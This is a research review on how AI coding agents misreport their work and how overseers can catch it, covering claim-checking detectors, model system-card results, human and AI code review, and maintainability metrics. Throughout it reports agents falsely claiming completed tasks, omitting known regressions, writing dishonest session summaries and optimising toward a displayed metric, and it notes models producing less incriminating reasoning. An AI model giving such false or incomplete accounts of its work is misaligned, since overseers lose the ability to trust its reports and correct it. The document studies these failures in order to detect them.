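F1        = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 88.9%

macro-F1  = (F1 for unfaithful + F1 for faithful) ÷ 2
          = (88.9% + 97.2%) ÷ 2 = 93.06%
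```

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline missed it. But FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had never checked that the file existed. The researchers accepted that claim, since the command normally creates the file.

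These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. They also left out claims they could not settle from the records, which are probably the hardest. FaithDetector can compare a claim only with the records it has, so it would probably miss a mistake like Kimi's deletion in explainshell, which the agent's own test seemed to justify.

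Advani's results are much less encouraging. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read customer-service trajectories and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50%. Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 64%, when it could not see the agent's closing message. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence of success, and giving them a checklist or the full task specification did not fix this.

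A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 83% on tasks it had not seen. Flagging the most suspicious tenth of all runs would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flags would be false alarms. The classifier also has to be trained separately for each setting, because its score fell to about 67% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

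FaithDetector may do better because it uses a newer model, or because it checks one claim at a time instead of judging the whole task. Missing information is a less likely explanation, because Advani's judges did poorly even when they had the full task specification.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies publish a system card with a major new model, describing its known problems and its safety tests, some of which check for false claims about finished work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the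 falsehood fairly harmless.

The figures from an earlier test are second-hand. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes them from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5. Models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%.

In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and gave a misleading account of 40 of them. The failures in Anthropic's test were part of the session the model had to summarise, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent had to recognise, without an error message, that it had not opened some files. Fable 5 may therefore report visible failures much more reliably than gaps in its own work, although two tests by different organisations can't establish that.

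OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's safety overview does not break this figure down, so it does not show whether false completion claims fell by the same proportion. Smyth and colleagues note that the card for GPT-5.6 listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding.

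Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To stop such claims, the company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Tang and colleagues also suspect that training rewards working code and signs of completion more than accurate reporting, but neither study tested this.

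### Unnoticed errors, omitted failures and contradicted claims

An agent's report may be false because the agent didn't notice an error, noticed a failure but left it out, or asserted something that its own record contradicts. In the last case, the agent may have overlooked the record or made the claim despite having understood it.

Unnoticed errors seem to be the most common of these in coding. They include most of the silent misses in chained requests, and probably most of the AgentSWE reports that described a poor product as finished. The pull-request case is another example, since the agent apparently didn't realise where the pull request came from.

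One of the nine false reports in AgentSWE came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was improving an office assistant. After its second round, the agent wrote down that the average score had risen but four tasks had got worse, one of them falling from 97 to 0. The version from that round was delivered, and the final report left out all four regressions.

Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. This contradicted the feedback from one round earlier, in which both practice cases scored 5 out of 100 and no citations matched. Other claims were untested. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports for both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

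Establishing what an agent had noticed is harder, especially once its software has condensed the record of a long task. The model's written reasoning might help, but it may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains. Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only agents' claims with the record.

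### Which false claims would leave traces in code

The cases from Yang and colleagues and from AgentSWE allow a rough check of how often an agent's false claim corresponds to something visible in the code.

| What the agent reported | What the record showed | What the final code contained |
|---|---|---|
| It had added tooltips in seven places | One button had no tooltip | An import that nothing used |
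| Sessions from the main branch no longer appear in a list | An early exit skipped the filter in some cases | A filter that works only some of the time |
| A search now shows all serious findings | The page still asked for 100 results | A new default that the page overrides |
| The pull request was done | The agent had pushed to the wrong repository | Nothing unusual |
| The program had safer file handling | The delivered file was identical to the original | Nothing new |

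A dead-code tool would probably flag only the unused import. Liu and colleagues found unused imports among the ordinary clutter in AI-written commits, so this one would not stand out. The filter and the new default run in some circumstances, and someone would have to know their purpose to see the fault.

The last row is the reverse of an abandoned implementation, because the report described code that was missing from the delivery. GPT-5.5 wrote the safer file handling in its fourth round, but AgentSWE delivers whichever version scored best on the practice cases, and that was the third. The agent may have been describing its latest work accurately, but a search of the delivered code would find no trace of the safer file handling.

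An error the agent never noticed can leave faulty or unreachable code, but no rejected attempt. A false claim about an action, such as running a test or reading a file, leaves nothing in the code. A failure the agent omits from its report is the most likely of the three to leave an abandoned implementation, as in the parser example, but only if the failed attempt changed the project's files and the agent didn't clean up. Tracing leftover code to the steps that wrote it suggests that little of it comes from debugging, though that method could not distinguish abandoned solutions from other leftover code.

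Reading the code more closely may not help much either. In AgentSWE, a language model graded the source code of every newly created agent without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, agents that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 out of 100 for their code, compared with 45.8 for those that scored above zero.

### Leftover code and report accuracy in the same runs

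None of these studies measures both leftover code and the accuracy of the agent's report on the same runs. Tang and colleagues found that faulty code and misreporting occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would have if unrelated. This association is weak, and it concerns code that did not work, whereas leftover code may work.

Wang and colleagues come closest to auditing agents' reports against their records, in the 33 AgentSWE runs where an agent delivered an extension to an existing product. In 28 of them, some of the added features were missing, never called or only partly implemented. In 13, while running, the extended product made claims that its records contradicted. The paper does not give the overlap, but the totals mean that between 8 and 13 runs had both problems. About 11 would be expected if the two were unrelated, so even the maximum of 13 would be only slightly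 more than chance. The claims also came from the extended product, not from the agent that wrote the code.

Researchers could test the link between leftover code and unfaithful reports directly by running a claim checker such as FaithDetector on the reports from runs whose leftover code they have already traced. As with duplicates, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often leftover code accompanies unfaithful reports than faithful ones. If it came with 60% of the unfaithful reports in Yang and colleagues' sample and 30% of the others, finding it would raise the chance that a report is unfaithful from 37% to about 54%. FaithDetector was correct on 91% of the individual claims it flagged, so an overseer who has the trajectory would probably learn more from checking the report against it than from looking for leftover code.

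## What human and AI reviewers notice

In many projects, a person or another model already reviews an agent's code before anyone merges it, so a debt metric has to catch something that these reviewers miss.

### Patches that passed the tests

The best evidence on what careful reviewers catch is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by agents, without telling them who wrote each one. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the main analysis covers those that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The newest models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the results describe agents from 2024 and 2025.

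The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share at half to two-thirds, which matches METR's unadjusted figures.

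The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for instance, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). METR charts these reasons by model but gives no totals in the text. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on its predecessor mainly in quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. An engineer who spoke to LeadDev noted that few were for breaking other code. The maintainers therefore noticed both untidy code and mistakes that the hidden tests had missed.

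It is less clear whether the maintainers would have noticed an abandoned implementation. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches, or told the maintainers to ignore them, because nobody had asked the agents to clean up. Those files were some of the leftovers most likely to point to a failed attempt. The tasks were also small. The developers' own patches changed about 17 lines on average, so there was little room for an abandoned implementation such as a second parser.

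### Duplicates and the tone of review comments

A reviewer can spot a needless check by reading the patch, but has to know the rest of the project to spot a duplicate. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked at both duplication and reviewers' reactions. To measure duplication, they used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers representing what the code does, so that two functions with the same job should get similar numbers even if their text differs. A pull request's score is its single closest match:

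```text
redundancy score = highest similarity between
                   any new function and any existing function

new function A: closest existing match 0.35
new function B: closest existing match 0.90   -> score 0.90
```

The researchers left out functions that someone had only moved or renamed. In 617 pull requests to one Python project, crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The higher score for agents is consistent with the rewriting that Ma and colleagues found in their experiments. The size of the gap is uncertain because a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match and so tends to score higher, and the paper reports no adjustment for this.

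Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on human reviewers' comments in a larger set of Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human ones, which more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that reviewers overlook problems in agents' code because it looks plausible enough to make them less careful.

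However, tone is a poor measure of what a reviewer noticed. A reviewer who has found a duplicate may write a neutral comment such as "Please call the existing helper instead", and an angry comment could be about anything. People may also be less inclined to get angry with a program. The classifier was trained on general English, and the researchers acknowledge that it may misclassify technical discussion. They also measured duplication in one project and emotion across many, and did not check whether reviewers of the most redundant pull requests mentioned the redundancy.

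*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) uses a more direct measure: whether a comment names existing code outside the change. In one project, a reviewer pointed an agent to a function in a file that its pull request had not touched. Such references appeared in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, with no robust difference from comments on humans' pull requests. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many references. But reviewers also name existing code for reasons other than duplication, such as to point out a convention, so the share that concerned duplicates is unknown.

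If agents duplicate code about twice as much as people, similar rates of comments about duplication would mean that more of the agents' duplicates get through review. Neither study tested this by counting duplicates and comments about them in the same pull requests, but it would fit what reviewers mostly write about. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), the largest group of comments on agents' pull requests was about function and logic (38.5%). *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) puts correctness and reliability at 44.4% of expert reviewers' comments, code quality at 19.2% and design at 3.6%.

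### Work that nobody visibly reviews

Reviewers can't notice anything in code they never open. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded reviews in AIDev projects with at least 100 stars and compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
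|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Across all projects, a person visibly took part in reviewing only about one in six of the agents' pull requests. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing both about equally often, so the low overall figure seems to have more to do with the projects than with AI authorship.

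About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of those on human pull requests. Most of the rest fall into a category that includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the study can't show how closely anyone read the code. A maintainer may also read a patch carefully and merge it without commenting.

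For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests by hand. Of the 364 that maintainers merged, 79.1% showed no edits by a reviewer and no revisions in response to a request for changes. Of the 353 they rejected, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as inactivity or a competing pull request, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the agent failed, and a merge does little to show that anyone looked for leftover code.

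Reviewers rarely cite code debt when they reject a pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) sampled 654 rejected pull requests, 545 of them by agents. Reviewers called the solution more complex than necessary in one of the agents' pull requests (0.2%) and objected to the design in 0.9%. But 69% of the agents' pull requests were rejected without explanation. METR's maintainers, who had to give a reason, did cite code quality, so reviewers may notice more debt than they write down.

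Some mistakes get past review. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged pull requests by agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for those by people. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that across 182 repositories, agents' code caused a larger maintenance burden in projects that merged more code without review. Skipping review may be part of the reason, but projects that skip it could also be less careful in other ways.

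### Descriptions that match the changes

A reviewer short of time may rely on the pull request's description. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) scored how well descriptions matched the commit messages in the same pull request, with 1 as a perfect match. Agents scored slightly lower (0.86) than people (0.88). On the same scale, the paper compared individual commit messages with ones a model wrote from the code change alone, and agents scored higher (0.72) than people (0.68). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were slightly more consistent with their code than people's were.

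These scores are weak measures of honesty. The first compares two texts that usually have the same author, so an agent that repeats a false claim in both will score well. In the parser example, the description and the commit message could both read "Replace the settings parser", which falsely implies that the program now uses the new parser. Even the comparison with the code might not expose this, because the patch does add a new settings parser, and a message written from the patch would use many of the same words.

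*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) looked for direct conflicts between descriptions and code, such as a described change that the code doesn't contain. It found serious conflicts in only 1.7% of agents' pull requests. Those pull requests took 3.5 times longer to merge, perhaps because reviewers noticed the conflict or because the work was unfinished. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in far more reports, 37%, but they counted much smaller errors and could check claims against the trajectories.

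### AI reviewers

AI reviewers may be no better than humans at spotting mistakes, even though they have time to read everything. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with finished requests from BOBA-Bench. For each of ten models, they paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones by the same model for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed every implementation separately, without knowing which model had written it. They could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

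| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
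| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven models accepted nearly everything, and the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. Tossing a coin for each implementation would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, and every model did worse than that. GPT-6 Astra did worse because it usually gave both versions the same verdict, which suggests that its verdicts depended more on something the two shared, such as the request, than on whether the code worked.

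Suppose 10 of 100 submissions are wrong. At these rates, Opus 5.5 would reject about nine submissions, including two of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject about 59, including six of the wrong ones, which is no better than rejecting 59 at random.

Running tests didn't help much. Reviewers ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews, but those tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own mistakes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' mistakes, even though nobody had told them who wrote the code. A model that misreads a request when writing the code may misread it the same way when reviewing. Goel and colleagues found that models were also poor at auditing their own patches for leftover code.

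Even a crude warning is useful if it is accurate. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one round of repairs. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. They also tested false alarms on two GPT models. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain. GPT-6 Astra would raise too many false alarms to be a useful source of these warnings. Opus 5.5 would raise few enough, but would miss about three-quarters of the mistakes.

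## Maintainability metrics as warning signals

Researchers used code metrics to predict defects long before coding agents existed. Their studies show how much we can learn from these metrics about code written by people, but it is less certain whether we can learn anything from them about code written by agents.

### Predicting defects in human projects

In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack. The system had about 45 million lines of code, compiled into 2,465 binaries. Nagappan and Ball counted a line as churned if someone had added or changed it between the two versions. This definition includes new code, so it is broader than Harding and Kloster's measure of quick rewrites.

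A thousand churned lines matter much more in a binary of 2,000 lines than in one of 100,000. A model built from totals, such as the number of churned lines, explained only about 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines. Relative measures, such as the share of a binary's lines that had churned, did much better. That share had a rank correlation of 0.88 with defects per thousand lines, and the relative measures together separated fault-prone binaries from the rest with 89% accuracy. Part of the correlation may arise because both figures are divided by the binary's length, so a short binary can score high on both with few churned lines and few defects.

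Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues (2010), in *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, looked for a pattern that is closer to a failed attempt. They give the example of a method in Eclipse, a programming tool, that developers changed nine times. Every change was a fix, and one of them went back to an earlier version. The researchers suspected that repeated attempts like these would show up as bursts, meaning several changes to one component in quick succession:

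```text
builds in which a component changed:   10, 11, 13, 30
burst:                                 10, 11, 13
isolated change:                       30
```

They tested this on 3,404 binaries from Windows Vista and compared bursts with other predictors:

| Predictor | Flagged binaries that were defect-prone | Defect-prone binaries that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
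| Churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Change bursts | 91.1% | 92.0% |

Bursts of code changes predicted defects best at Microsoft, but only because developers there committed code when they thought it was ready. In Eclipse, where anyone could commit any change at any time, bursts predicted defects no better than ordinary change activity did.

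An overseer usually has to judge one change at a time, which is harder than ranking the parts of a finished system. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, 2013) built models to predict which changes would introduce defects, using more than 250,000 changes from 11 projects. The models used 14 factors, such as the number of files a change touched, the lines it added and the developer's experience. They identified 64% of the changes that introduced defects, and their overall accuracy was 68%. A reviewer who read the riskiest changes first and stopped after a fifth of the changed code would find 35% of the changes that introduced defects, compared with about 20% from reading a random fifth.

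Another problem with metrics of the code itself is that most of them rise with size. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, studied classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it, in a large C++ telecommunications program. The metrics that earlier studies had linked to faults were linked to them here too, but none was once the researchers accounted for class size. An invented example shows how this can happen, using coupling to mean how much a class depends on other classes.

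| | Low coupling | High coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Short classes with a fault | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Long classes with a fault | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All classes with a fault | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Coupling seems to double the risk, but it makes no difference among classes of similar length. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that a 2014 study also found this size effect for most object-oriented metrics. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objected to treating size as a confounder. A confounder must causally precede the other variable, and nobody can measure class size any earlier than many of these metrics.

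That dispute matters less for predicting faults than for explaining them. Lines are easy to count, so a complexity metric is useful as a warning only if it adds information beyond the line count. In SlopCodeBench, the erosion metric did not seem to, since code length correlated more strongly with the next checkpoint's pass rate than any of the nine versions of erosion did.

### What carries over to agents

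El Emam and colleagues describe the usual theory behind these metrics, which is that tangled code puts a mental burden on the people who work with it, so they make more mistakes. An agent may find different things hard. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* makes a similar point, that people's ideas of clean code may not suit a model that reads it through a context window.

Some of the 14 factors that Kamei and colleagues used should still apply to agents. A change that touches 20 files gives an agent more to break than a change to one. But developer experience and the number of people who have worked on a file mean much less when the same model writes everything.

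Change bursts are the most appealing of the older signals because they come from repeated attempts at the same thing. In the parser example, switching to the new parser and back would appear as a small burst only if the agent committed after each stage. Cursor's browser swarm made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak and tolerated small errors, so its commit history probably resembles Eclipse's more than Microsoft's. A trajectory would record the attempts, but repeated cycles of failed or discarded edits were only a weak sign of failure in the runs that Shu and colleagues analysed.

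Researchers could train a model like the one from 2013 on agents' changes if they knew which changes had caused bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) looks for these changes by identifying bug fixes from words such as "fix" or "crash" in the commit message, then tracing each fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. By this measure, agents' pull requests carried no higher risk of defects than people's. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* found more verified fixes after agents' pull requests, so the comparison is unsettled. This method also finds only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed.

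### What a flag is worth

Suppose a debt metric flags 60% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of successes. These rates are close to those of Kamei and colleagues' models, whose recall of 64% and accuracy of 68% imply that they wrongly flagged a little over 30% of harmless changes. The assumption may be generous, because a single debt metric would have to match models that used 14 factors.

```text
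odds after a flag = odds before × (share of failures flagged
                                   ÷ share of successes flagged)
                  = odds before × (60% ÷ 30%)
                  = odds before × 2
```

Doubling the odds can mean very different things. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, while agents in BOBA-Bench that had not yet failed went wrong at about 4% of requests. The same flag would give these results:

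| Per 1,000 cases | Unfaithful reports | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 370 | 40 |
| Bad cases flagged | 222 | 24 |
| Good cases wrongly flagged | 189 | 288 |
| Flags that are right | 54% | 8% |
| Unflagged cases that are bad | 25% | 2% |

With reports, an overseer who followed up every flag would find something wrong about half the time, though it might be as minor as a miscounted to-do list. With requests, the overseer would have to check 312 pieces of work to find 24 failures. At a failure rate of 4%, a metric would have to flag failures at 24 times the rate it flagged successes for half its flags to be correct. If it flagged 60% of failures, it could flag no more than 2.5% of successes.

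The flag's usefulness also depends on whether it is applied to single requests or whole chains. In BOBA-Bench, 61% of attempts at a chain of 20 requests included at least one failure. If the flag worked equally well on whole chains, it would be right about 76% of the time, but an overseer who assumed every chain contained a failure would already be right 61% of the time. The flag also wouldn't show which requests had failed.

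SlopCodeBench, CodeThread and BOBA-Bench do not report these two rates for a debt metric. SlopCodeBench gives correlations, and CodeThread's regression found no clear relation between four metrics of inherited code and later failure. *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, from November 2026, leaves it to a future benchmark to determine which code properties predict agents' later failures.

### How accurate a warning has to be

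A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth having if acting on it takes little work. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much agents gain from a warning that doesn't identify the error. They restored five models to the point just after a silent miss and continued the conversation by telling the agent that external verification had failed and asking it to fix the repository and submit again.

The models repaired 29% to 45% of their misses in one attempt. After a successful repair, the next request failed in 3% to 12% of cases, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so this gap overstates the benefit of a repair. But the message itself clearly mattered, because when three of the models got the same broken code in a fresh conversation without it, they did no better on the next request than if they had carried on.

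More specific warnings worked better. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its misses, compared with 30% after the bare message, and Kimi K3 repaired 47%, compared with 29%. Repeating the bare message achieved as much after about three rounds. A debt metric could point to a duplicated function, but not to requested behaviour that the code lacks.

The false-alarm trial by Cuadron and Gupta gives a rough limit on how often a warning can be wrong. In 100 chains of requests, every failed request triggered a warning, as did a fixed share of the correct submissions. A chain counted as complete only if every request passed before the next one began.

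| Correct submissions wrongly rejected | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings at all | 49% | 44% |
| None | 64% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 58% |
| 20% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 53% | 47% |

Differences of a few points between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance, but both agents seem to have lost part of the gain by the 20% row. The agents nearly always changed something in response to a false alarm, but broke working code less than 2% of the time. The alarms still used up effort, accounting for more than a fifth of all calls to the model at a rate of 30%.

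These warnings never missed a failure, but a debt metric would miss some. At the assumed 60% detection rate, the metric could give at most about 60% of the gain from perfect warnings, or 9 to 10 percentage points, because a chain with an unflagged failure stays incomplete. Averaging the rows for 20%, 30% and 40% evens out some of the noise and gives a loss from false alarms of about 7 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this rough estimate, a flag with a 30% false-alarm rate would help the agents very little.

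The same flag would keep most of its benefit at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 4% of requests fail, only one flag in five would then be correct. That would frustrate a human reviewer, but an agent can recheck its work in a few steps.

The timing of a warning also affects how much harm it does. In BOBA-Bench's main setting, each request starts a new conversation, so an agent that receives a warning has to work out again what it built. Even accurate warnings raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test by 3 to 9 percentage points. When 10% of correct submissions drew false alarms, 3.5% to 11.4% of those alarms led the agent to break something, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the chains without warnings, 76% with perfect warnings, 71% with a 10% false-alarm rate, and 67% with a 50% rate. The differences are within or close to the margin of error,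 but they suggest that a warning is safer while the agent still has its work in context.

### Complexity reports during a run

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* uses metrics to improve code, rather than to detect failure, by showing them to agents as they work. After each turn in which an agent changes code, a tool measures the changed functions. A complexity report lists those with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, and a coverage report lists changed lines that the agent's own tests never run. One complexity report listed a new function, `attrib`, with a score of 18, three times the limit.

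The researchers gave some agents one of the two reports, some both, some only a general reminder to keep the code readable and tested, and some no message. Comparison with the reminder group separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of being asked repeatedly to tidy up.

They ran four models on three benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 Python libraries from specifications. SlopCodeBench asks them to extend their own programs, and SWE-EVO to update existing projects to the next release. This table compares agents that got both reports with those that got only the reminder:

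| Benchmark and model | Erosion with the reminder | Change in erosion | Change in hidden tests passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit0** | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.070 | +4.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.096 | +4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.054 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.261 | +3.3 |
| **SlopCodeBench** | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.433 | −2.4 |
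| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.504 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | −5.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.687 | −2.8 |

DeepSeek's fall on SlopCodeBench is slightly larger than its starting value because the comparison includes only problems with results from both groups. Every fall in erosion in the table is statistically significant, but none of the changes in correctness are. On SWE-EVO, where most of the code predates the agent's work, erosion fell by only a few thousandths.

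The complexity report caused the improvement in structure. Coverage reports alone did not reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench they increased it for three of the four models. The reminder sometimes greatly reduced erosion too. It lowered Haiku's erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.383, which left little for the reports to improve.

The two reports together may reduce correctness. Pooled over the four models, they lowered the SlopCodeBench pass rate by 1.7 points, with a range from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. A different statistical model, however, showed a small but significant loss. The complexity report alone showed no sign of lowering the pass rate, with a pooled change of +0.3 points.

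The paper suggests that simpler code may help only in much larger programs, which is possible but untested. It also suggests that many failures come from misread specifications or missed edge cases in code that is already simple. If so, these failures can't be found by measuring complexity or fixed by reducing it.

### When agents work towards the metric

With the complexity report, all four models kept erosion on SlopCodeBench close to zero at every checkpoint, while the share of hidden tests they passed stayed roughly the same as with the reminder, between 67% and 78%. The erosion score might have been useful to an overseer before the reports were introduced, but afterwards it provided almost no information, because programs with excellent scores still failed many tests.

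When an agent tries to improve a score, the score can stop reflecting what it is supposed to measure, even if the agent does not intend to deceive. For example, splitting a long function into several short ones can lower erosion even if the program has as many branches as before. The researchers checked for this by merging every function that had only one caller into that caller, then measuring again. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna on SlopCodeBench, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained.

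Dividing a long function is often good programming, so the lower scores do not mean the agents cheated. In 17 of the 20 largest reductions that the researchers read by hand, the agents had split the code into named, testable parts. The three models also wrote 14% to 21% fewer branches on SlopCodeBench, so some of the simplification was real, though much less than the fall in the score suggested.

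An overseer could steer agents with one metric and hide another from them. The researchers hid the verbosity score this way, and it also improved for those three models on SlopCodeBench. A hidden metric is harder to game, but it can still shift when agents change their style, and the overseer would then have to work out again what score is normal.

The same problem can arise without any reports, since a project's standing instructions often include rules about duplication or function length. Anyone using a debt metric as evidence needs to know what the agent was told about it. A sudden rise in duplication might be more informative in a project with a rule against it than in one without, though nobody seems to have tested this on agents.

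### Comparing the possible signals

| Signal | What it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level of debt | The final code | Failures in tidy code |
| Change from the project's own baseline | Earlier versions of the code | Failures that add little code |
| Unreachable new code | The patch and a map of which functions call which | Missing features, and misplaced code that something else calls |
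| Parallel implementations | The whole codebase and a way to match functions by purpose | Attempts that the agent deleted or never saved |
| Error-hiding code | The patch and knowledge of the intended behaviour | Wrong results that raise no error |
| Trajectory checks | The full record and the agent's report | Mistakes that nothing in the record reveals |
| Hidden tests | Tests that the agent can't reach | Requirements that nobody thought to test |

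The absolute level of a maintainability metric is the easiest signal to compute and probably the least useful. It varies with the model, the prompt and the project's design, as the high verbosity of the Transformers library showed.

Comparing a project with its own past removes some of these differences, much as relative churn worked better than total churn in Windows. The baseline should be the erosion score's usual rate of growth, since erosion rose in 77% of SlopCodeBench runs. If each request normally adds 0.02 to the score and one adds 0.15, that request is worth checking, though it might be an ordinary feature that needed many branches.

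Unreachable new code has the clearest link to failure, but Cuadron and Gupta found that it accounted for only 7% to 11% of failed requests. With 8.6% of all requests failing, a tool that caught every such case at the 7% figure could wrongly flag no more than about one in 150 correct requests if half its flags were to be right. Unused helper functions and code written for a later request could easily cause more false flags than that.

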